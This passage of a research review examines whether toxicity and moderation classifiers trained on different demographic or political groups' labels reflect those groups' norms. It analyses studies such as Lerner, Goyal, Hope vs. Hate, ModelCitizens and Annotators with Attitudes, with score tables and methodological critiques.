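Lerner and colleagues asked raters in the United States about fair moderation instead of toxicity. They showed the raters pairs of similar comments that mention different social groups. One pair consisted of a question about how many Muslims live in a town and the same question about Lutherans. Raters could answer that deleting one comment and keeping the other would be unfair, that deleting one was more justifiable than deleting the other, or that deleting either one alone would be fine. For most analyses, the researchers counted every answer except "unfair" as accepting different treatment.

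One thousand people judged 20 pairs each, which gave at least ten raters for each of 1,500 pairs. Lerner and colleagues had picked these pairs from an earlier dataset because people strongly disagreed about them. This disagreement made the pairs hard to learn from, and classifiers trained on them alone did little better than chance, so they added the remaining pairs from the earlier dataset.

Most of those older pairs came only with raters' guesses about how the average American would answer, so the classifiers predict such guesses rather than the raters' own views. Raters aged 38 or over had 0.85 times younger raters' odds of accepting different treatment when they gave their own opinion, but 1.27 times the odds when they guessed the average American's. A classifier that learned the older raters' guesses perfectly would therefore misrepresent how their own standards differ from those of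 younger raters.

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 divisions of the data. The control classifiers learned from everyone's labels.

| Groups (A / B) | A-trained on A / B | B-trained on A / B | Control on A / B | Own-group advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 62.0 / 60.7 | 62.7 / 59.8 | 63.4 / 60.4 | −0.8 |
| White / non-White | 66.5 / 58.4 | 58.1 / 55.6 | 64.5 / 57.4 | 2.8 |
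| 38 and over / under 38 | 59.1 / 55.0 | 62.9 / 60.5 | 66.0 / 60.0 | 0.85 |

All of these scores are low, since random guessing would score 50. The own-group advantage is negative for gender. Classifiers trained on men's labels predicted women's labels slightly better than classifiers trained on women's labels did, and classifiers trained on women's labels were slightly better at predicting men's labels.

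The own-group advantage of 2.8 points for race is the largest in any of these experiments, but it comes entirely from White raters' labels. The White-trained classifiers led by 8.4 points on those labels and by 2.8 points on non-White raters' labels. A likely reason they led on both is that White raters made up two thirds of the combined pool and so supplied more training data. The non-White group also combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and other raters, who may not share a standard that a classifier could learn.

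Politics has three groups, so the matrix has nine scores.

| | Democrats' labels | Independents' labels | Republicans' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat-trained | 57.7 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Independent-trained | 57.5 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Republican-trained | 58.0 | 63.8 | 58.9 |

For politics, the own-group advantage is −0.4 points, meaning that classifiers trained on a group's own labels predicted them slightly worse than classifiers trained on other groups' labels. Republican-trained classifiers were the best at predicting Democrats' labels, and Democrat-trained classifiers were the best at predicting independents' labels. All three kinds of classifier predicted independents' labels better than the other groups' labels, by about five points. The groups still answered differently. The odds of guessing that the average American would accept different treatment were 0.68 times as high for independents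 as for Democrats, and 1.13 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats.

The classifier results may not show this difference because Lerner and colleagues re-tuned the thresholds for each test group, which can hide such a difference. They also chose the training settings separately for each group. For example, they trained the non-White classifiers for ten passes through the data and the White classifiers for six. Each group's data included only the pairs its members had rated. The rows of the matrix can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the raters' opinions.

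### Combining the group classifiers

Lerner and colleagues then combined their nine kinds of group classifier into an ensemble that decides by majority vote. Each group's classifier gets one vote, however many raters the group has, whereas the control gives every label equal weight and is therefore influenced most by large groups.

| Labels from | Ensemble | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 66.1 | 62.2 |
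| Men | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| White raters | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Non-White raters | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| 38 and over | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| Under 38 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Democrats | 61.4 | 57.7 |
| Independents | 70.6 | 66.0 |
| Republicans | 63.1 | 61.7 |

The ensemble was significantly better for eight of the nine groups. The researchers also divided raters into 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble was significantly better for nine of these combinations, and the control was not significantly better for any.

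Lerner and colleagues suggest that the ensemble helps by reducing the influence of groups that supplied more labels. That may be part of the reason, but combining several networks usually improves accuracy because their mistakes partly cancel out. Even the combination with the most raters in the control's data, of the 24 tested, gained 3.3 points (non-White men aged 38 or over who are Democrats). A fairer comparison would be with an ensemble of nine classifiers trained on randomly chosen raters.

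The ensemble also helped younger raters much less than older ones. It scored higher for all 12 combinations of raters aged 38 or over, but for only seven of the 12 younger combinations. These results give a platform with mostly young users little reason to expect an improvement.

### African American and LGBTQ raters

Goyal and colleagues recruited raters by identity instead of splitting an existing pool. They formed one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of raters who were neither. All the raters were aged 18 to 35 and lived in the United States. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news stories. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans, and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

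On average, the pools rated toxicity almost the same. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The gap was larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's.

Many disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, each identity pool's average toxicity rating differed by at least one point from the control pool's on a four-point scale. One comment sarcastically pointed out that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white. All the African American raters called the comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another comment mocked the habit of calling white attackers mentally ill instead of terrorists. All the control raters called that one toxic, and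 none of the African American raters did.

These examples suggest different standards, but the researchers picked them from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. Complete splits like these can also happen by chance. If 2,550 of the comments were so ambiguous that each rater was equally likely to call them toxic or not, about five would split this way.

Goyal and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on each pool's ratings and tested each classifier on three outside test sets. One of these sets, HateCheck, is a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors. The scores are AUCs, and the last row shows Perspective's, which Jigsaw had trained on far more data.

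| Classifier | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-trained | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| LGBTQ-trained | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| African American-trained | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

The LGBTQ-trained classifier was the best of the three on two test sets and the worst on the third. Goyal and colleagues conclude that ratings from specialised pools can make up for having less data, because this classifier beat Perspective on HateCheck. But the control-trained classifier also beat Perspective on HateCheck, so the raters' identity can't be the whole reason. With only one classifier per pool, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference between pools is due to chance.

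They also checked whether words such as "gay" caused false alarms, by measuring how reliably toxic comments without the word scored higher than harmless comments with it. Compared with the control-trained classifier, the LGBTQ-trained one did better for "queer" and "homosexual" and slightly better for "gay". The African American-trained one did worse for "gay" and "queer". One would expect this if LGBTQ raters recognise harmless uses of these words more easily. But both classifiers did better than the control for "muslim", although the researchers had selected neither group of raters by religion.

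None of these tests scores a classifier against the three pools' labels, so they don't measure own-group advantage. The data could be used to measure it, because the pools rated the same comments and gave equal numbers of ratings, and Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 ratings. A researcher could train a classifier on each pool's labels and score it against all three sets without paying new raters.

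### Fine-tuned language models

More recent experiments fine-tune (further train) existing large language models on each group's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with seven models that write responses to users instead of classifying comments. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of each model on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters.

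Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the new responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant.

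In each pair, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the harsher group. Women rated the original responses as more toxic than men did. Liberals gave them lower marks for emotional awareness than conservatives did, and White raters gave them lower marks than Black raters did. This resembles the Wikipedia results, where stricter raters produced more sensitive classifiers. But because a single outside judge scored every model, the experiment provides only one column of a score matrix and can't show whether women would prefer the responses of the women-trained models.

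How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. That gap is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) fine-tuned separate models on the labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and applied them to unlabelled comments. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped raters by their labelling behaviour rather than their demographics, using how often they call a tweet sexist, how often they agree with the majority, and how evenly their answers are split.

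Among its 348 raters of English tweets, the share of tweets that a rater called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. Some of that range comes from the tweets, because each team of six rated a separate set of about 57, but it is far wider than the gaps of about two to seven percentage points between demographic groups in the Wikipedia data. The dataset is poorly suited to a score matrix because only six people rated each tweet, so a group's label could come from only one or two of them.

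Other datasets would let researchers study traits that the Wikipedia data doesn't record. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists several, including IndoToxic2024 and CREHate. IndoToxic2024 records Indonesian raters' religion, ethnicity, disability and presidential vote, and CREHate has raters from five English-speaking countries.

### Recurring patterns and conflicts

The score matrices for classifiers, including the one from 2017, contain 21 comparisons between a group's own classifiers and others on that group's labels. The group's own classifiers scored higher in ten of them. We would also expect ten if it made no difference whose labels a classifier learned from, or if one group's classifiers were better on everybody's labels.

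Training effects were larger than own-group advantages for first language, age, education and race, but they did not consistently favour the same groups. Older raters' labels produced better classifiers for personal attacks, while younger raters' labels produced better ones for fair moderation, by nearly five points. The two experiments used different age limits and questions, and the fair moderation experiment predicted raters' guesses about other people's views. There is little reason to think either result reflects a general difference between older and younger people.

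The results for gender conflict mainly over whose labels are harder to predict. In both experiments on toxicity ratings, classifiers missed more of what women called toxic than of what men did. But F1 was slightly higher on women's labels for personal attacks, and balanced accuracy was about two points higher on women's labels for fair moderation. So women's labels may be harder to predict only in that set of toxicity ratings. Own-group advantages for gender were close to zero, ranging from −0.8 to 0.7 points out of 100.

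First language, education, race and politics each have only one complete matrix, so the large own-group advantage for White raters still needs to be tested in a second experiment. None of these studies compared its real groups with randomly formed ones.

The choice of data may also have hidden some differences in norms. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* finds that raters' traits help a model most when there is plenty of training data and raters disagree little about the training comments but a lot about the test comments. It studied models that receive each rater's traits as input, but similar conditions probably help separate classifiers too. Lerner and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that people disagreed about, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues had only a few thousand training comments per trait. Both experiments were therefore poorly suited to detecting any standard that a group's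 members shared.

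## Comparing group-trained classifiers on comments nobody has labelled

A score matrix requires test comments that every group has rated, and such comments are scarce and often unrepresentative. A researcher can instead run the group-trained classifiers on a large sample of new comments, count how often they disagree, and read the comments they classify differently. Some researchers call this a noise audit, after a book by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues about how much competent decision-makers differ on the same cases.

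### From disagreements to changed decisions

Suppose a platform runs two classifiers, one trained on women's ratings and one on men's, on 50,000 of its own comments, and they disagree on 1,500, or 3%. Only the women-trained classifier flags 1,000 of these, and only the men-trained one flags the other 500. Per million comments, switching from the women-trained classifier to the men-trained one would restore 20,000 comments and remove 10,000 others. That changes 30,000 decisions, although total removals would fall by only 10,000. With a sample this large, the margin of error is only about 1,500 per million.

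Running the classifiers on unlabelled comments from a platform gives an estimate of how often they disagree there. A score matrix can give this estimate only if its test comments resemble what people post on the platform. But this audit doesn't show which classifier reflects its group's norms, because a classifier that flagged comments at random would also disagree with the others a lot.

Some of the 30,000 changes may also have nothing to do with gender. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same labels. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that performed about as well as the published version. On average, two of these copies disagreed on 8.3% of test texts. For a second classifier with 16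 copies, the figure was 6.9%. Copies sometimes disagreed even on texts where all the human raters had agreed. Several test datasets were designed to be difficult, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary comments.

The researcher should therefore retrain each group's classifier several times and subtract the average disagreement within groups from the disagreement between them. If women-trained classifiers flag a comment in a share *p* of runs and men-trained ones in a share *q*, the result for that comment is

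[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

The difference between the rates at which two groups' classifiers flag a comment is 1 if they always make opposite decisions and 0 if they flag it equally often. In an invented example, replacing one group's classifier with the other's changes 30,000 decisions per million comments. If retraining on the same labels changes 2% of decisions, or 20,000 per million, only about 10,000 of the 30,000 changes are due to whose labels the classifier learned.

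Classifiers can also disagree because one is stricter than the other. If one flags 8% of comments and another flags 5%, they must disagree on at least 3% of comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which tests language models as labellers of news comments, controls for this by reporting results both at some models' own cut-offs and at cut-offs that make models flag as many comments as the human labels do. Disagreement that remains at equal flag rates comes from which comments the classifiers flag, rather than how many.

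Human moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. That rate covers only cases that came up for moderation, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate for all comments.

### Training on each party's labels

*Hope vs. Hate* applies this design to American politics. The researchers collected 1.4 million YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and selected 3,750 for labelling. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent rated each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or as irrelevant to it. Each political group had 125 raters, who each rated 30 comments.

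The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on each political group's labels. They ran the three copies on 50,000 unseen comments from each channel. The table shows Cohen's kappa for each pair of groups.

| Pair | Human raters | Models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats / independents | 0.477 | 0.670 |
| Democrats / Republicans | 0.408 | 0.572 |
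| Republicans / independents | 0.396 | 0.573 |

Rearranging the kappa formula gives the share of comments that two models label differently, (1 − *κ*)(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers' model trained on majority labels classified about 77% of comments on the three channels as irrelevant, 17% as negative, 5% as positive and 2% as neutral. If the party-trained models use the labels in similar proportions, *p*ₑ is about 0.62. The Democrat-trained and Republican-trained models would then label roughly 160,000 comments per million differently, and the Democrat-trained and independent-trained models roughly 125,000. Not all of these differences would change a moderation decision, since a platform would probably treat neutral and irrelevant comments alike.

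The researchers conclude that raters' political biases carried over into the models. The Republican-trained model does differ from the other two, but noisier labels could have the same effect. For 30 batches of comments, the researchers had two people from the same political group rate each comment. Kappa was 0.500 between independents, 0.446 between Democrats and 0.368 between Republicans. The average for Democrats and Republicans is 0.407, and kappa between a Democrat and a Republican was 0.408, so raters from these two parties agreed with each other about as well as with members of their own party.

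That comparison is rough because the same-party figures cover fewer comments, but it still makes it hard to tell whether the Republican-trained model learned a different standard or just learned from less consistent labels. Each comment has only one rater per party, so a "Republican label" is one person's answer, and a careless rater affects 30 labels. Training two models on separate halves of the Republican raters would help distinguish these explanations. If those two models also agreed at only about 0.57, politics would not be needed to explain the gap.

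The split comments are also inconclusive. The Republican-trained model gave a positive label to a comment defending transphobia as a fear like any other, and a negative label to one attacking the ban on transgender people in the US military. The other two models did the reverse. This might reflect Republican views, but the written guidelines defined "positive" as supportive of LGBTQ+ people, and opposing the ban clearly fits that definition. Some raters may have used "positive" for comments they agreed with, or the second comment's angry tone may have led the model to label it negative. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so a random sample of split comments would be needed to show how common such cases are.

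LGBTQ+ raters differed more consistently from other raters. In all three political groups, they were 3.5 to 6.0 percentage points less likely to call a comment irrelevant. The researchers also trained separate models on the labels of LGBTQ+ and other raters, using only comments that both had rated, and the model trained on the other raters' labels called more comments irrelevant. So a difference between raters did seem to carry over into a model. It may reflect knowledge rather than norms, because LGBTQ+ raters may recognise references that other people miss.

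### Why the models agree more than the people do

For every pair of political groups, the models trained on their labels agreed with each other more than the raters did. One likely reason is that training averages out individual raters' inconsistency. In the earlier invented example of raters with identical opinions, two raters have a kappa of only 0.24, but two classifiers trained on thousands of their labels could both learn to flag exactly the nasty comments, which would give a kappa of 1. We would therefore expect higher agreement between models even if the parties' standards were identical, so it doesn't show that training erased a political difference.

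All three models also started as copies of Llama 3, so they may misread the same sarcasm. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the original Llama and found kappas of 0.25 to 0.29, which they interpret as a substantial shift in behaviour. This makes it unlikely that the models agree because they kept Llama's original judgements. However, much of the shift may be Llama learning the task, since training on majority labels raised its accuracy on a held-out set from 55% to 85%. The models could still share blind spots inherited from Llama. Fine-tuning a different base model for each party would show how much this matters.

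A third possible reason is that the people and the models judged different comments. The researchers picked 900 of the 3,750 labelled comments because an earlier model had been uncertain which of two labels applied. The models' 150,000 comments were an ordinary sample, and most had nothing to do with LGBTQ+ issues. Kappa doesn't correct for how hard the comments are. Measuring the models' agreement on labelled comments left out of their training would remove this difference.

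### Testing untuned models against each party

The researchers also asked three language models to label the 3,750 comments without training them on any of the raters' labels. The table shows the percentage of labels that each model matched.

| Model | Democrats' labels | Independents' labels | Republicans' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 58.6 | 55.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5 | 52.6 | 49.5 |
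| Llama 3 8B | 51.4 | 50.9 | 48.1 |

All three models matched Republicans' labels least often, about three to four points less than Democrats'. The researchers suggest that the models' biases are closer to those of Democrats and independents. That may be right, but Republicans' labels were also the least consistent, which would probably make them harder for any model to match. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because independents' labels were the most consistent, yet every model matched Democrats' labels slightly more often. Those leads are one point or less, though, so they are weak evidence of a political leaning.

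### Nine classifiers on three million comments

*Hope vs. Hate* builds on an earlier and larger audit, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. In it, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran nine classifiers on a million YouTube comments from each of the same three news channels. They trained eight of the classifiers themselves, each on a different public dataset. The ninth was Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier.

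Fleiss' kappa for the nine classifiers was 0.27 on CNN comments, 0.25 on Fox News and 0.22 on MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments received no flags, about 17.5% received a flag from exactly one classifier, and only 0.03% received flags from all nine. For each comment flagged by only one classifier, a platform using any of the other eight would leave it up.

These classifiers disagreed far more than the party-trained models did, but their training data differed in much more than the raters. The datasets came from different platforms and used different definitions of offensive speech. The share of offensive examples in the eight training sets ranged from 9% to 83%, and a classifier trained mostly on offensive examples will tend to flag more. The audit therefore measures how much the choice of dataset matters, and raters' norms could account for only part of that effect.

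In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes also found large differences between seven moderation systems given identical content. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, they built test sentences by combining "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase. The systems were more consistent about sexual orientation, race and gender than about class, education and interests. Artificial sentences make such patterns easy to see, but they can't show how many decisions would change on a real platform.

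### Predicting what another party finds offensive

Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked people to rate 2,310 of the comments. About 20 people rated each one, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. Each rater said whether the comment offended them and how offensive they thought people from each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers call the second judgement vicarious offence.

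The next table covers the 1,110 comments that the researchers had not selected by topic. The third column shows how well one group's predictions matched the other group's own answers. The last column shows how well the predictors would have done by giving their own opinions instead. Both columns are Cohen's kappas between majority answers.

| Predictors | Group they predicted | Prediction | Predictors' own opinion |
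|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans are both the least understood group and the worst at understanding others, but the gaps between groups are modest. More strikingly, trying to take another group's perspective helped very little. Predictions were at most 0.04 better than the predictors' own opinions, and in two of the six cases they were worse.

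Democrats and independents agreed with each other about what would offend Republicans (kappa 0.49) more than either group's predictions agreed with Republicans' own answers. The gap was larger for 600 comments that mentioned abortion. Republicans and independents had a kappa of 0.57 on what would offend Democrats, but their predictions matched Democrats' own answers no better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). Agreement between two classifiers can mislead in the same way, because both may have learned the same error about a group's standard.

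On 600 comments that mentioned guns, the kappas between the three groups' own answers were all between −0.04 and −0.01. Political differences alone probably don't explain such low agreement, since people with opposing views on guns should still agree that some insults are offensive. Careless answers may have contributed, or too few of the comments may have been clearly offensive to most people.

If people can't reliably predict another group's reactions, only the group's own members can show which classifier is faithful. With two groups, only the split comments affect the own-group advantage in accuracy, so several members of each group can label a random selection of those instead of the whole sample. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of comments, about 500 split comments would provide as much information as the 10,000 test comments calculated earlier for Al Kuwatly and colleagues' experiment.

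## Testing a finished moderation model against each group's labels

Outside researchers usually can't retrain the model they want to examine. Its owner may keep the training labels private or have stored only combined labels, which can't be split by rater group. Researchers can still collect new labels from several groups and compare the finished model's decisions with each set. This design, a fixed-model audit, fills in one row of the score matrix.

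### The steps and the measures

The auditor picks comments that the model did not see in training, ideally a random sample from the site where the model will run. Equal numbers of people from each group rate every comment, all answering the same question. The auditor runs the model on these comments, records its version and threshold, and scores its output against each group's labels.

The simplest measure is the correlation between the model's scores and a group's ratings. It needs no threshold, but it doesn't reflect how strict the group is. If one group rates every comment a point higher than another, the model correlates equally well with both. Sensitivity and specificity reflect strictness, and they separate comments the model misses from those it wrongly flags. To allow for unreliable labels, the auditor can also compare the model's agreement with a group to the agreement among the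 group's members.

The shuffling test takes little compute when the model is fixed, because the auditor can reassign raters to random groups thousands of times and rescore the same decisions without retraining. The auditor can also compare several models. If they all do worst on the same group's labels, as three untuned language models did on Republicans' labels of LGBTQ+ comments, the labels may be the cause.

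### Why a low score does not reveal who labelled the training data

Suppose a company trains a model only on group A's labels, and the model learns A's majority opinion perfectly. Group B holds the same opinions. An auditor collects one label from each group for each of 1,000 comments, half of which both groups consider toxic. A's members are careless and disagree with their group's opinion on 10% of comments, while B's members do so on 2%.

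The company trained the model only on group A's labels, but the model matches 90% of A's labels and 98% of B's. An auditor might wrongly conclude from these figures that the company had left A's labels out of the training data. The table shows the results after accounting for agreement within each group.

| Cohen's kappa | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with one member | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Two members with each other | 0.64 | 0.92 |
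| First row divided by second | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| First row divided by square root of second | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dividing the model's agreement with each group by the agreement between that group's members overcorrects for labeling errors and makes the model look better suited to group A. Agreement between two members is lowered by both members' errors, while the model's agreement with one member is lowered only by that member's errors. Dividing by the square root of the members' agreement accounts for this difference and shows that the model fits both groups as well as their labels permit. The auditor still can't tell which group supplied the training data, because group B's labels could have produced the same model.

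### Perspective and raters' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran an early audit of this kind on Perspective, grouping raters by beliefs as well as demographics. In a first study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about seven attitudes, such as support for unrestricted speech and "language purism", the belief that there is one correct way to use English. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African-American English as very slightly more racist (0.09).

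For the audit, 173 people rated 571 other posts. Each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Sap and colleagues split the raters at the average score for each attitude and correlated Perspective's toxicity scores with the ratings from each half. They compared the two correlations with Fisher's transformation:

*z* = (artanh *r*₁ − artanh *r*₂) / √(1/(*n*₁ − 3) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3))

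where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of observations behind the correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂.

On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The researchers infer that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black language in a similar way to the high scorers. But a correlation doesn't measure whether Perspective's scores are too low overall. The low scorers may also have rated nearly all of these posts as very racist, which would leave little variation for Perspective's scores to correlate with. And when the same people rated how offensive the posts were, which is closer to what Perspective predicts, the two groups' correlations did not differ significantly.

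The statistical evidence is also weak. The published *p*-value for the difference between 0.29 and 0.17 is 0.056, but this seems to be one-sided, since an ordinary two-sided test with about 630 ratings of anti-Black posts gives about 0.11. The researchers made 80 such comparisons, and 13 had a *p*-value below 0.05. If all the tests were one-sided in whichever direction the data pointed, chance alone would produce about eight *p*-values below 0.05.

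The results for African-American English are firmer. The correlation between Perspective's scores and racism ratings was 0.22 higher for women than for men, and 0.14 higher for language purists than for other people. Even these tests treat ratings by the same person as independent, however. Sap and colleagues call the audit a pilot and hope for more thorough ones.

Nobody will be able to repeat this test on Perspective after the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February and offers users no direct help moving to another tool. *"You" Is Not Toxic* already uses Detoxify, a classifier trained on Jigsaw data, instead of Perspective. Researchers can do similar work with a substitute, but auditing it doesn't show whose standards Perspective reflected.

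### Labels from the people a post targets

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from outsiders in *ModelCitizens*. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, from an existing dataset. They had GPT-4o write Reddit-style conversations around the statements, which added 4,302 posts with context. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

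The two sets of labels differed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these cases, outsiders called the post toxic and members did not, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders were more lenient than members.

These differences are not quite differences in norms, because raters were asked how toxic the post was *to the targeted group*. Outsiders therefore had to predict other people's reactions, and the raters who predicted other parties' offence were bad at it.

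Much of the 27.5% disagreement between members and outsiders could also be noise. Krippendorff's alpha averaged about 0.36 across posts about the eight groups. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average scores of two random sets of three raters should then correlate at about 0.63. If the scores are normally distributed and 40% of posts are toxic, two such sets would label about 27% of posts differently, which is about as often as members and outsiders disagreed. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real difference, because random noise should not make outsiders stricter about posts on women and more lenient about posts on Asian people.

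Suvarna and colleagues then tested ten existing systems on 669 posts, using members' labels as the correct answers. The table shows six of those systems and LlamaCitizen, a model the researchers trained on members' labels. Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from the published accuracy and F1, assuming 40% of the test posts are toxic, as in the whole dataset. All figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
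|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.6 | 20.6 | 13 | 89 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6 | 32.2 | 22 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 50 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 69.0 | 89 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2 | 69.6 | 88 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 71.2 | 94 | 54 |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2 | 71.8 | 79 | 73 |

Perspective is no more accurate than a program that never flags anything, which would be right about 60% of the time. Llama Guard 3 and o4-mini have nearly the same accuracy as each other but make opposite mistakes. Llama Guard 3, built for moderation, misses half of what members call toxic, while o4-mini, a general-purpose model, flags almost half of what they accept.

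The researchers suggest that systems score poorly because developers rely too much on outsiders' labels, but this doesn't fit the three dedicated moderation tools very well. Outsiders called more posts toxic than members did, so a model trained on their labels should flag too much, yet all three tools flag too little. The researchers' threshold of 0.7 probably explains part of Perspective's under-flagging. The suggestion fits the general-purpose models better because they flag too much, although a model that is merely cautious would do the same.

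The dataset contains outsiders' labels for the same posts. Scoring every system against these labels too would help show whether it reflects outsiders' standards. A system that does should match outsiders' labels better than members' labels.

Retraining raises the same difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on labels from different sources and tested each version on members' labels.

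| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Members and outsiders combined | 74.9% |
| Members | 75.2% |

Outsiders' labels alone account for eight of the 11 points gained. The model trained on members' labels was right on about 19 more posts than the one trained on outsiders' labels, and on only two more than the one trained on both. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' labels may be a more reliable signal. That is possible, but a single column of a score matrix isn't enough to tell whether outsiders' labels reflect a different standard or are poorer training data.

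### Changing the written criterion

If language models reliably follow the policy in their prompt, a platform could have them apply a community's own rule, regardless of who labelled their training data. An auditor can test whether a model follows the policy by changing the rule while keeping the model and the comments the same.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested language models with three rules. The first prohibits harsh or explicit wording, the second harmful intent, and the third usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to get away with murder breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B judged such a question unsafe under both rules.

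The table covers texts that break either the intent rule or the instructions rule, but not both. It shows how often, as a percentage, each model gave the right answer under both rules.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 34 | 47 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 53 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 22 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 | 29 | 24 | 15 |

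A model that ignored the rule would score zero, and one that tossed a coin for each answer would score 25. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, every model scored below 25, which suggests that they usually judged a text the same way under either rule. They were generally better at distinguishing the wording rule from the other two.

The reference answers came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people. It scored each text on six features, such as the presence of concrete steps, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Five people with backgrounds in language processing checked 200 texts. Their majority vote matched 84% of the intent labels and 98% of the instructions labels, so errors in the reference answers probably can't explain scores as low as 7%. Newer models may follow rules more closely.

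A platform that rewrites its prompt to suit a community should check the model's decisions on comments where the old and new rules differ. If those decisions don't change, the model is still applying the standard it used before. Overall accuracy can hide this, because the two sets of rules give the same answer on most comments.

### How labels from language models differ from human ones

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, which can leave human raters only checking the labels or not involved at all, so systematic errors in the models' labels matter. *"You" Is Not Toxic* examines 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments, each labeled by several people. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% of them toxic, compared with 7.6% by majority vote of the human raters.

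Haiku was stricter than human raters, especially on comments that used second-person words. Among comments that the human majority considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labeled a friendly recommendation to read an article toxic when it addressed "you" and non-toxic when it was about "they". All seven language models in the study over-flagged second-person address, even those that flagged no more comments overall than people did.

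This bias changes conclusions about online discussion. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth, while the human labels show it falling by 0.12 points. On a sample of about 60,000 comments, rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false rise worse.

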